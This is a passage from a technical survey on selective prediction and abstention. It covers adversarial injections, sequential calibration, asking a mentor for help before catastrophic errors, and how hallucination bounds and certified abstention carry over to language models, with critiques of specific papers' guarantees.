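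With thresholds, the adversary can force a learner that never abstains to err on every inserted input by placing each one in the gap. The consistent selective strategy abstains there and makes no mistakes. It also rarely abstains on clean inputs, however many inputs the adversary inserts. A clean input can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier clean input on its side. Of n+1 clean inputs, at most two are the closest on their side, and each is equally likely to have come last, so the last one falls in the gap with probability at most 2/(n+1). Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs therefore grows like 2 ln T, which is about 28 for a million rounds.

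For intervals, whose star number is infinite, the zero-error strategy may abstain on every new clean input. Allowing one mistake fixes this. The learner looks at the nearest past example on each side of the new input, answers with their label if they agree, and abstains if they differ. It errs only when the first input with label 1 appears among 0s. After that, it abstains only on inputs in the two gaps at the ends of the interval, where clean inputs fall on the order of log T times in total.

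Goel and colleagues extend this to any class of finite VC dimension D, if the learner knows the clean distribution. Let ρₖ be the probability that hypotheses in the version space can still label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. Then ρ₁ is the probability of the disagreement region, and ρₖ is zero for k above D.

1. Start with k = D.
2. For a new input x, compute what ρₖ would become if x had label 0, and what it would become if x had label 1.
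3. If both values are at least 60 per cent of the current ρₖ, abstain. Otherwise, answer with the label that gives the larger value.
4. Once ρₖ is at most T^(−k), lower k by 1. At k = 1, answer only where all surviving classifiers agree.

After a mistake, the version space has the smaller of the two values of ρₖ, so ρₖ falls by more than 40 per cent. This can happen only about 2k ln T times before ρₖ reaches T^(−k). Summing over k gives a bound of order D² log T on the number of mistakes.

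Clean inputs rarely cause an abstention. If the version space can label some k inputs in every way both when x has label 0 and when x has label 1, then it can label all k+1 inputs, including x, in every way. The learner abstains on x only if k fresh inputs have this property with probability at least 0.2ρₖ. Averaged over clean x, that probability is ρₖ₊₁. While the learner works with k, ρₖ₊₁ is at most T^(−(k+1)) and ρₖ is still above T^(−k), so by Markov's inequality a clean input triggers an abstention with probability at most 5/T. Over the whole stream, this adds at most about five abstentions for each k.

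*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) removes a factor of D by combining all the ρₖ in one weighted sum instead of working through them one at a time. For D = 10 and a million rounds, this lowers the bound on mistakes from about 1,460 to 480, and the bound on expected abstentions on clean inputs from 46 to 2.

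Both methods need to know the clean distribution in great detail. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the obvious way to estimate the required probabilities from samples would take a number of draws that grows like T to a power of order D. With T = 1,000 and k = 3, for example, the learner has to recognize probabilities of one in a billion.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

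A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution cannot simply estimate it from the stream, because the adversary may have supplied any share of the examples. Edelman and Goel prove that such a learner can be forced to make order √T mistakes and clean abstentions in total, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

Each function in the class labels the nodes of a tree, giving label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf and label 0 to all others. The learner does not know the correct path. A million rounds are split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are random children of the next node on the path, which has 1,000 children, exactly one of them with label 1. The adversary chooses one block at random to be clean and inserts all the others. The learner cannot tell which block is clean because they all look the same.

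If the learner answers 0 until the exceptional child appears, it makes one mistake in about 63 per cent of the blocks, or about 630 mistakes in total. If it always abstains, all 1,000 abstentions in the clean block count against it. Combining the two policies doesn't help, because an abstention has a one in 1,000 chance of counting, which is about the same as the chance that an answer on a new child is wrong. A learner that knew the clean distribution would recognize the clean block, so it could answer 0 there, risking one mistake, and abstain everywhere else without penalty.

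Changing the number of blocks produces a range of trade-offs. With T^α blocks of T^(1−α) rounds each, always answering 0 leads to order T^α mistakes, and always abstaining leads to T^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that for every learner and any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected abstentions on clean inputs, again at VC dimension 1. Over a million rounds with α = 1/2, the learner must expect at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 abstentions on clean inputs.

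Yu and Blanchard also give the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. AbstainBoost runs many simple learners, each with its own collection of past examples, and combines them so that it needs only one learner whose examples all happen to be clean. It assumes an oblivious adversary, who fixes the insertions in advance. When mistakes are balanced against abstentions, the bounds on both grow like T^(3/4), apart from factors of D and log T. These factors are large enough that, with the hidden constants set to 1, the bound on abstentions exceeds a million at a million rounds even for D = 1.

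Blanchard and colleagues close the gap between these two results.

| Clean distribution | Source | Mistakes, order | Clean abstentions, order |
|---|---|---|---|
| known | Goel and colleagues | D² log T | D |
| known | Blanchard and colleagues | D log T | constant |
| unknown | Yu and Blanchard | T^(3α), α ≤ 1/3 | D² T^(1−α), times a power of log T |
| unknown | Blanchard and colleagues | T^α, α < 1 | D T^(1−α) |

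Their method for the unknown case assigns weight βᵏ to each set of k past examples that the class could still label in any combination, given all the other labels seen. The user picks β, which should be small. The learner answers only if being wrong would cut the total weight by at least a quarter. Each new example multiplies the total by at most 1+β, and the total never drops below 1, so the learner makes mistakes on at most a fraction of about 3.5β of the rounds.

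The bound on abstentions uses the random order of the clean inputs. At any time, at most about 2D/β of the inputs so far would each cause an abstention if it came last. The latest clean input is no more likely to be among them than any earlier clean input, so abstentions become rarer as clean inputs accumulate. The published version also gives older examples more weight, which removes a factor of log T.

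The upper bounds for the unknown case again require an oblivious adversary. Blanchard and colleagues prove similar bounds against an adversary that can react to the learner, for classes with extra structure, including linear classifiers. But for p features, their mistake bound has an additional term of order p⁵ log⁵ T, which is about 16 million for two features and a million rounds if the constant is 1. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether any such result holds for every class of finite VC dimension.

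### Calibration on arbitrary sequences

A forecaster who announces a chance of rain each day can aim for calibration without assuming anything about the weather. For each stated probability p, the gap is the absolute difference between the number of rainy days that had that forecast and p times the total number of days that had it. The sum of these gaps over all values of p is the cumulative calibration error, and dividing it by the number of days T gives the average error used in earlier sections.

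No deterministic forecaster can keep this error small on every sequence. An adversary who knows the forecasting method can compute each forecast in advance, choose rain if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and choose dry weather otherwise. Every day with a forecast of 0.3 is then rainy, and every day with a forecast of 0.8 is dry. Each day adds at least 0.5 to the total error, so the average is at least 0.5.

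The forecaster can defeat this adversary by randomizing. The adversary can still know the method but has to choose the outcome before the forecaster draws the forecast. In *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, Dai and Fishelson (2026) credit Foster and Vohra (1998) with the first bound, an expected cumulative error of order T^(2/3). They also describe a proof by Hart that starts by giving the forecaster information it doesn't have.

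Suppose the forecaster knows the probability with which the adversary will choose rain each day, and rounds it to the nearest of K evenly spaced values. Over T days, rounding adds at most 1/(2K) to the calibration error each day, or T/(2K) in total. Chance also adds error, because the number of rainy days at each stated value varies around its expectation. For a value stated on n days, the typical deviation is at most √n/2, and these deviations sum to at most √(KT)/2 over all K values. With a million days and 100 values, rounding and chance each contribute at most 5,000, so the average error is about 0.01 a day. In general, setting K to about T^(1/3) bounds the total error at about T^(2/3).

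The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then shows that the forecaster doesn't need to know the adversary's strategy in advance. If the forecaster has a good reply to every randomized strategy the adversary might announce, it also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well against all of them. This proves that the strategy exists but gives no efficient way to compute it.

The exponent 2/3 stood for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) achieves an exponent below 2/3 with an efficient algorithm. Dai and Fishelson prove the best explicit upper bound so far, of order T^0.662942288. The true rate could be anywhere between that and the best lower bound, of order T^0.54389, which Dagan and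 colleagues prove by constructing an adversary that forces this much error on every forecaster. Ignoring constants, the upper bound for a million rounds is about 9,500, compared with 10,000 for the classical one, and the lower bound is about 1,800.

*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that an adversary can force a smooth calibration error of order √T, which matches the existing upper bound. This error measure ignores sharp jumps between neighbouring forecasts. Fair coin flips cannot force this much error, because a forecaster can bias later forecasts slightly to cancel earlier gaps. The adversary in the proof shifts the chance of a 1 in response to the accumulated gap, which makes such corrections harder.

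A calibrated forecaster also gives an abstention guarantee on arbitrary sequences. The earlier bound on selective risk, t + (calibration error / coverage), still holds because proving it requires only counting rounds, with no assumption that the examples come from a distribution. As before, calibration alone does not guarantee any coverage.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

Adding up mistakes makes sense only if the learner can carry on after each one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell drop this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these chances over all T rounds. A 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe per round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. Instead of abstaining, the learner can ask a mentor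 what to do, but the share of rounds in which it asks must shrink as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, because any learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result needs two assumptions. First, the mentor's behaviour must belong to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense, such as a class of finite Littlestone dimension, for which some learner makes a bounded number of mistakes on any realizable sequence. Second, an action that the mentor takes at one input must be nearly as safe at similar inputs, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between the inputs.

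The learner proposes an action based on what it has learned so far, and asks for help if it has never seen the mentor take that action at a nearby input. A wrong action taken without help therefore adds little risk. Under the two assumptions, the gap between the mentor's and the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe tends to zero as T grows, and so does the share of rounds on which the learner asks for help. A later paper by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), covers problems in which each action also changes the situations that follow. It shows that both the reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow more slowly than T.

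The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless. It also depends on a distance measure that reflects danger. If two inputs are close under that measure but the safe action for one is fatal for the other, the learner may act without asking the mentor.

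## Which of these guarantees carry over to language models?

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It writes an answer by drawing one word or word fragment after another, so it can produce almost anything, including "I don't know". Most of the theorems so far concern a classifier that picks from a short list of labels and is correct if its pick matches the true label. A question answered in free text can have many acceptable answers in many wordings, so a person or a program has to grade each one, and both make mistakes.

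The questions that users ask also change over time, which can make a model wrong more often. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) calibrated the confidence of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on the trivia collection TriviaQA, and let it answer only when its stated probability of being right was above 0.65. On new TriviaQA questions, 23 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 63 per cent on NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google.

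Certificates from held-out examples carry over most easily because they require only a score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Calibration also carries over, but it has an unwelcome consequence.

### Why a calibrated text generator states falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. In its simplified setting, the training documents are drawn independently, each states at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The facts are arbitrary, like what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, so knowing some does not help to infer the others.

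Under one definition, a language model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in real text. This definition applies to statements, not individual words. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word but wrote mostly gibberish.

Suppose 20 per cent of the training documents state a fact that appears nowhere else in the collection. If we removed one document at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that the rest did not contain its fact. By this reasoning, known as the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 per cent of future documents will state facts absent from the training data.

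A model that only repeated facts from its training data would be miscalibrated, because it would give them a total probability of 1 when they make up only 80 per cent of real text. A calibrated model has to give roughly the remaining 20 per cent to statements that were not in its training data. It has no way to separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

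The usual name for a plausible false statement from a language model is a hallucination. With high probability over the training data, Kalai and Vempala's bound has the form

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − c₁ × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − c₂/√n,

where n is the number of documents and c₁ grows as the user demands more confidence. They also show that the first term cannot be larger in general, because some nearly calibrated models hallucinate no more often than this.

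The bound does not apply to every kind of fact. The titles of published articles usually appear in many places, and arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get either wrong. If a model invents references, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity. Kalai and Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

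The bound also depends on a regularity assumption that no unseen fact is much more common than the average one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption the error term grows in proportion to n. For birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, the bound would then be uninformative after a few hundred training documents.

### From generating text to judging it

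In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by comparing generation with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume the training distribution contains only texts from V. The test for the second task draws half of its examples from the training distribution and half uniformly from E.

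Any language model can take this test. It counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. If it misclassifies a share c of the test examples, then

generation error rate ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − γ.

Here γ measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid with their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof splits 2c into two parts, the share of errors that the model accepts and the share of valid text that it rejects.

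- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
- If the model rejects a share v of valid text, it must still give the rejected texts a total probability of at least v − γ. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so at most |V|/|E| of this total can go to valid texts. The rest goes to errors.

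Adding the two parts gives the bound. For example, suppose the model rejects a fifth of valid statements because they give birthdays that were not in its training data. Then c is at least 0.1, and with 364 wrong dates for every right one, the model generates errors at a rate of at least 0.197 − γ.

This result assumes nothing about how common each fact is, and it holds for any architecture. But applying it still requires showing that c is large. c must be large for arbitrary facts, because they have no pattern to learn. Spelling does have a pattern, and models rarely misspell words.

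Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps γ small, partly because a simple rescaling could otherwise improve the model. The rescaling sets the total probability of the texts the model classifies as valid to its true value and scales the rest so that the probabilities sum to one. This lowers the cross-entropy by at least 2γ², so if no such rescaling can lower it by more than 0.0002, γ is at most 0.01. The cross-entropy here is measured on the whole distribution, not on the training sample, as with the post-processing gap in the section on calibration.

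A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. It classifies only that sentence as valid and gives it probability 1, while real text rarely contains it. So γ is close to 1, and the lower bound drops to zero or below. The same is true of a model that only recites its training documents. The theorem therefore applies to models that imitate the distribution of their training text, and a model that departs from that distribution by abstaining can avoid the errors.

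Later training often causes such a departure. Kalai and Vempala reproduce curves from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. These curves measure calibration on exam answers, which is not the kind in either theorem.

### Grading that rewards guessing

If later training can teach a model to abstain, we need another explanation for why models still hallucinate afterward. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to grading, since most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

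Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and 64 on average if it guesses. Now suppose a right answer earns 1−τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining scores 0. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p(1−τ) − (1−p)τ = p − τ,

so answering is worthwhile only if p is above τ. With τ = 0.75, the model scores 15 if it abstains on the 40 unknown questions and −11 on average if it guesses. This is Chow's rule in another form, because maximizing this score is the same as minimizing the Chow loss with an abstention penalty of d = 1−τ.

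Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had noticed this flaw in right-or-wrong grading. They propose putting explicit penalties for wrong answers into the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh many main tests that reward guessing.

An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues tests part of this argument. They trained three models by reinforcement learning, using a penalty for wrong answers in some runs and right-or-wrong rewards in others, then scored every run with the penalty. On both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, every model scored 0.13 to 0.45 points higher per question when trained with the penalty. Models should do better on the score they were trained for, but the size of the difference supports the claim that rewards affect guessing.

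In the same experiment, the model trained with the penalty still scored below zero in five of the six cases, which is worse than never answering. A penalty removes the incentive to guess, but the model still needs accurate estimates of how likely its answers are to be right.

### Certified answers from held-out questions

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) caps the selective risk of seven open models. Dong and Shinnou sample ten answers to each question and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. The model answers if this measure is below a threshold, which they choose using Clopper–Pearson bounds computed on held-out questions.

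Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, certify a model that judges whether another model's answer is right. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If it is too uncertain, it reads three web search results and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The certificate covers the judge's verdicts, not the accuracy of the other model's answers.

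Both papers split each collection of questions in half 100 times, using one half to choose thresholds and the other to test them. The table gives averages over these splits. CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice, and HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

| Source | Model | Questions | Target risk | Achieved risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Shinnou | LLaMA-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 10% | 9.0% | 61% |
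| Dong and Shinnou | Vicuna-13B | CommonsenseQA | 10% | 7.1% | 13% |
| Dong and Shinnou | LLaMA-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 5% | 4.2% | 72% |
| Badshah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B as judge of Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 20% | 16% | 100% |
| Badshah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B as judge of Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open | 20% | 18% | 82% |
| Badshah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B as judge of Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 20% | 18% | 74% |

Neither paper's theorem covers the procedure that produced these figures. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at level δ/K. Their algorithm instead tries every score in the held-out data at the full level δ and keeps the highest threshold that passes. They justify this as fixed-order testing, but a fixed-order test must stop at the first failure, and theirs continues. If it did stop, it would end at the first threshold, which fails because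 it lets the model answer only one question.

Badshah and colleagues prove their guarantee for one fixed pair of thresholds, then search for the pair with the highest coverage. With 1,000 held-out questions, there can be a million pairs. They acknowledge this and also report results with δ divided by the number of pairs. At a target of 20 per cent, this correction reduces coverage from 82 to 5 per cent on NQ-Open, from 74 to 30 per cent on HotpotQA, and from 100 to 93 per cent on TriviaQA.

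The loss is large because the corrected test is strict. With 820 verdicts, a single fixed pair can pass with nearly 18 per cent of them wrong, but a pair tested as one of a million passes only if at most about 13 per cent are wrong. As Badshah and colleagues say, the correction is much too harsh, since neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts. A short list of pairs chosen on separate data would lose much less coverage.

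The guarantee is that the risk stays below the target for at least 95 per cent of held-out samples, so the averages in the table are not enough to show whether the uncorrected procedures are safe. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the achieved risk averaged 9.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the risk is roughly normally distributed across splits, it exceeded 10 per cent in about a tenth of them, though part of this variation is noise in the test half.

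A valid guarantee can also be misleading when the procedure rarely produces a threshold. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a target risk of 5 per cent, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the average risk in those splits was 5.5 per cent. The parameter δ limits the share of all samples, including those that produce no threshold, that lead to a bad threshold, meaning one whose risk exceeds the target. If δ is 0.05 and only 14 per cent of samples produce a threshold, up to 36 per cent of those thresholds could be bad.

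Badshah and colleagues also tested one kind of drift by repeating the web searches for the same questions about three months later. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the risk stayed below every target. This is reassuring about changes in the search results, but the test did not cover changes in the questions.

They credit the retrieved evidence for most of the coverage. In their own comparison, however, most of the gain on HotpotQA at the 20 per cent target appears to have come from changing the prompt. Coverage was 5 per cent without the second step, 57 per cent with a second prompt that contained no search results, and 74 per cent when search results were included.

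### What an imperfect grader does to the bound

A held-out certificate bounds how often the grader marks answers as wrong. If the grader passes some wrong answers, the true selective risk can be higher. For example, if it passes 30 per cent of them, a certified risk of 10 per cent allows a true risk of 0.10/0.7, or 14.3 per cent.

On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6, so a wrong answer may well pass if it names a person whose name is similar to the right one. They mark only 8.8 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B wrong. Terven and colleagues require an exact match with a listed answer, and they mark 43 per cent of the answers from Qwen3-14B wrong, even though the model abstained on a fifth of the questions. The models and prompts differ, but the gap is so large that the grading methods probably account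 for much of it.

Exact matching tends to err by rejecting correct answers. In a human review of 150 responses, Terven and colleagues found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong, and no wrong answers that it had marked right. A grader like this keeps a certificate on answers valid but reduces coverage.

When the certificate covers a judge's verdicts, a strict grader is no longer a safe choice. If exact matching wrongly rejects a correct answer, a judge that accepts the answer is marked wrong and a judge that rejects it is marked right. Badshah and colleagues mostly use another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the grader. Three of their four judges come from the same model family, and any mistakes those judges share with the grader would make their measured risk too low.

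A user can extend the certificate to cover the grader's mistakes by having people check a random sample of the held-out answers that the grader passed. If they check 300 and find none wrong, at most 1.2 per cent of passed answers are wrong, with 97.5 per cent confidence. Adding 1.2 points to a risk bound that also holds with 97.5 per cent confidence gives a bound on the true risk with 95 per cent confidence, assuming the people grade correctly.

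### Learning when to abstain

Better scores would allow more coverage at the same certified risk. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared two ways to improve abstention in Qwen3-14B. They either trained the model itself by reinforcement learning with the penalized score, or left it unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict whether each answer is right. They measured the results on test questions, without a finite-sample guarantee.

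On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20 to 31 per cent compared with the model's own calibrated confidence and lowered selective risk from 23 to 14.5 per cent, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. It also improved the average score on NQ-Open, but that score was still slightly below zero, so never answering would have been better.

The changes tried in reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains. This may be partly because the training method compares several responses to the same question and rewards those that beat the average of the others. If every response is an answer rather than an abstention, each has the same τ subtracted from its reward, so the penalty cancels out and the model learns nothing about abstaining.

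In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split each scientific question into conditions, check these against the evidence, and compute a score from the results. They report that abstaining on low scores greatly reduced errors. But the score uses only the most clear-cut of the essential conditions, so on the medical collection PubMedQA the system can answer "yes" with high confidence when the evidence supports one condition and doesn't address the others.

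### Stopping during reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, so they can also abstain partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a reward of 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong answer, and a fixed r to abstaining. Under their rule, the model abstains as soon as the probability that its final answer will be right, given the text so far, falls below r.

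They prove several results about this rule, all assuming that the model's chance of success is known exactly at every step. The rule's expected reward is at least as high as it would be without abstention or with the same comparison made only at the start. It is also at least as high as with the comparison made at one fixed later point, provided that no attempt that falls below r recovers by then.

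The last condition matters because waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose r is 0.35 and the chance of success is 0.3, but the next step will show whether the approach works, raising the chance to 0.9 with probability 1/3 and otherwise dropping it to 0. Abstaining now gives 0.35. Taking one more step, and abstaining only if the approach fails, gives an expected 0.9/3 + 0.35 × 2/3, or about 0.53.

Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal if the underlying model is optimal. But an optimal model always ends with the best answer available, so its chance of success never changes while it writes. It would abstain at the start or not at all, so the theorem does not show that stopping midway is ever optimal.

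In practice, a small network that reads the model's internal state estimates the chance of success. With unlimited data, it recovers the true chance if the network's class contains the right function, which is again a realizability assumption. The evaluation on OlympiadBench, a collection of competition mathematics problems, measured accuracy on answered problems when the models abstained 90 per cent of the time.

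| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Best method deciding at the start | Best method deciding after 100 tokens | Stopping at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The rule that can stop at any point did best, but it has access to more of each attempt than the other methods, and it saves somewhat less computation than deciding at the start.

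Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to achieve a chosen abstention rate, and the actual rate was within about 1.2 percentage points of it on average. They do not certify the selective risk, but a user could do so by fixing the rule and counting errors on held-out problems. Grading is less of an obstacle here because a program can check answers to mathematics problems. At the accuracy in the table, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would answer about 100 of 1,000 held-out problems and get about 9 of those wrong. The user could then certify with 95 per cent confidence that the selective risk is at most about 15 per cent.
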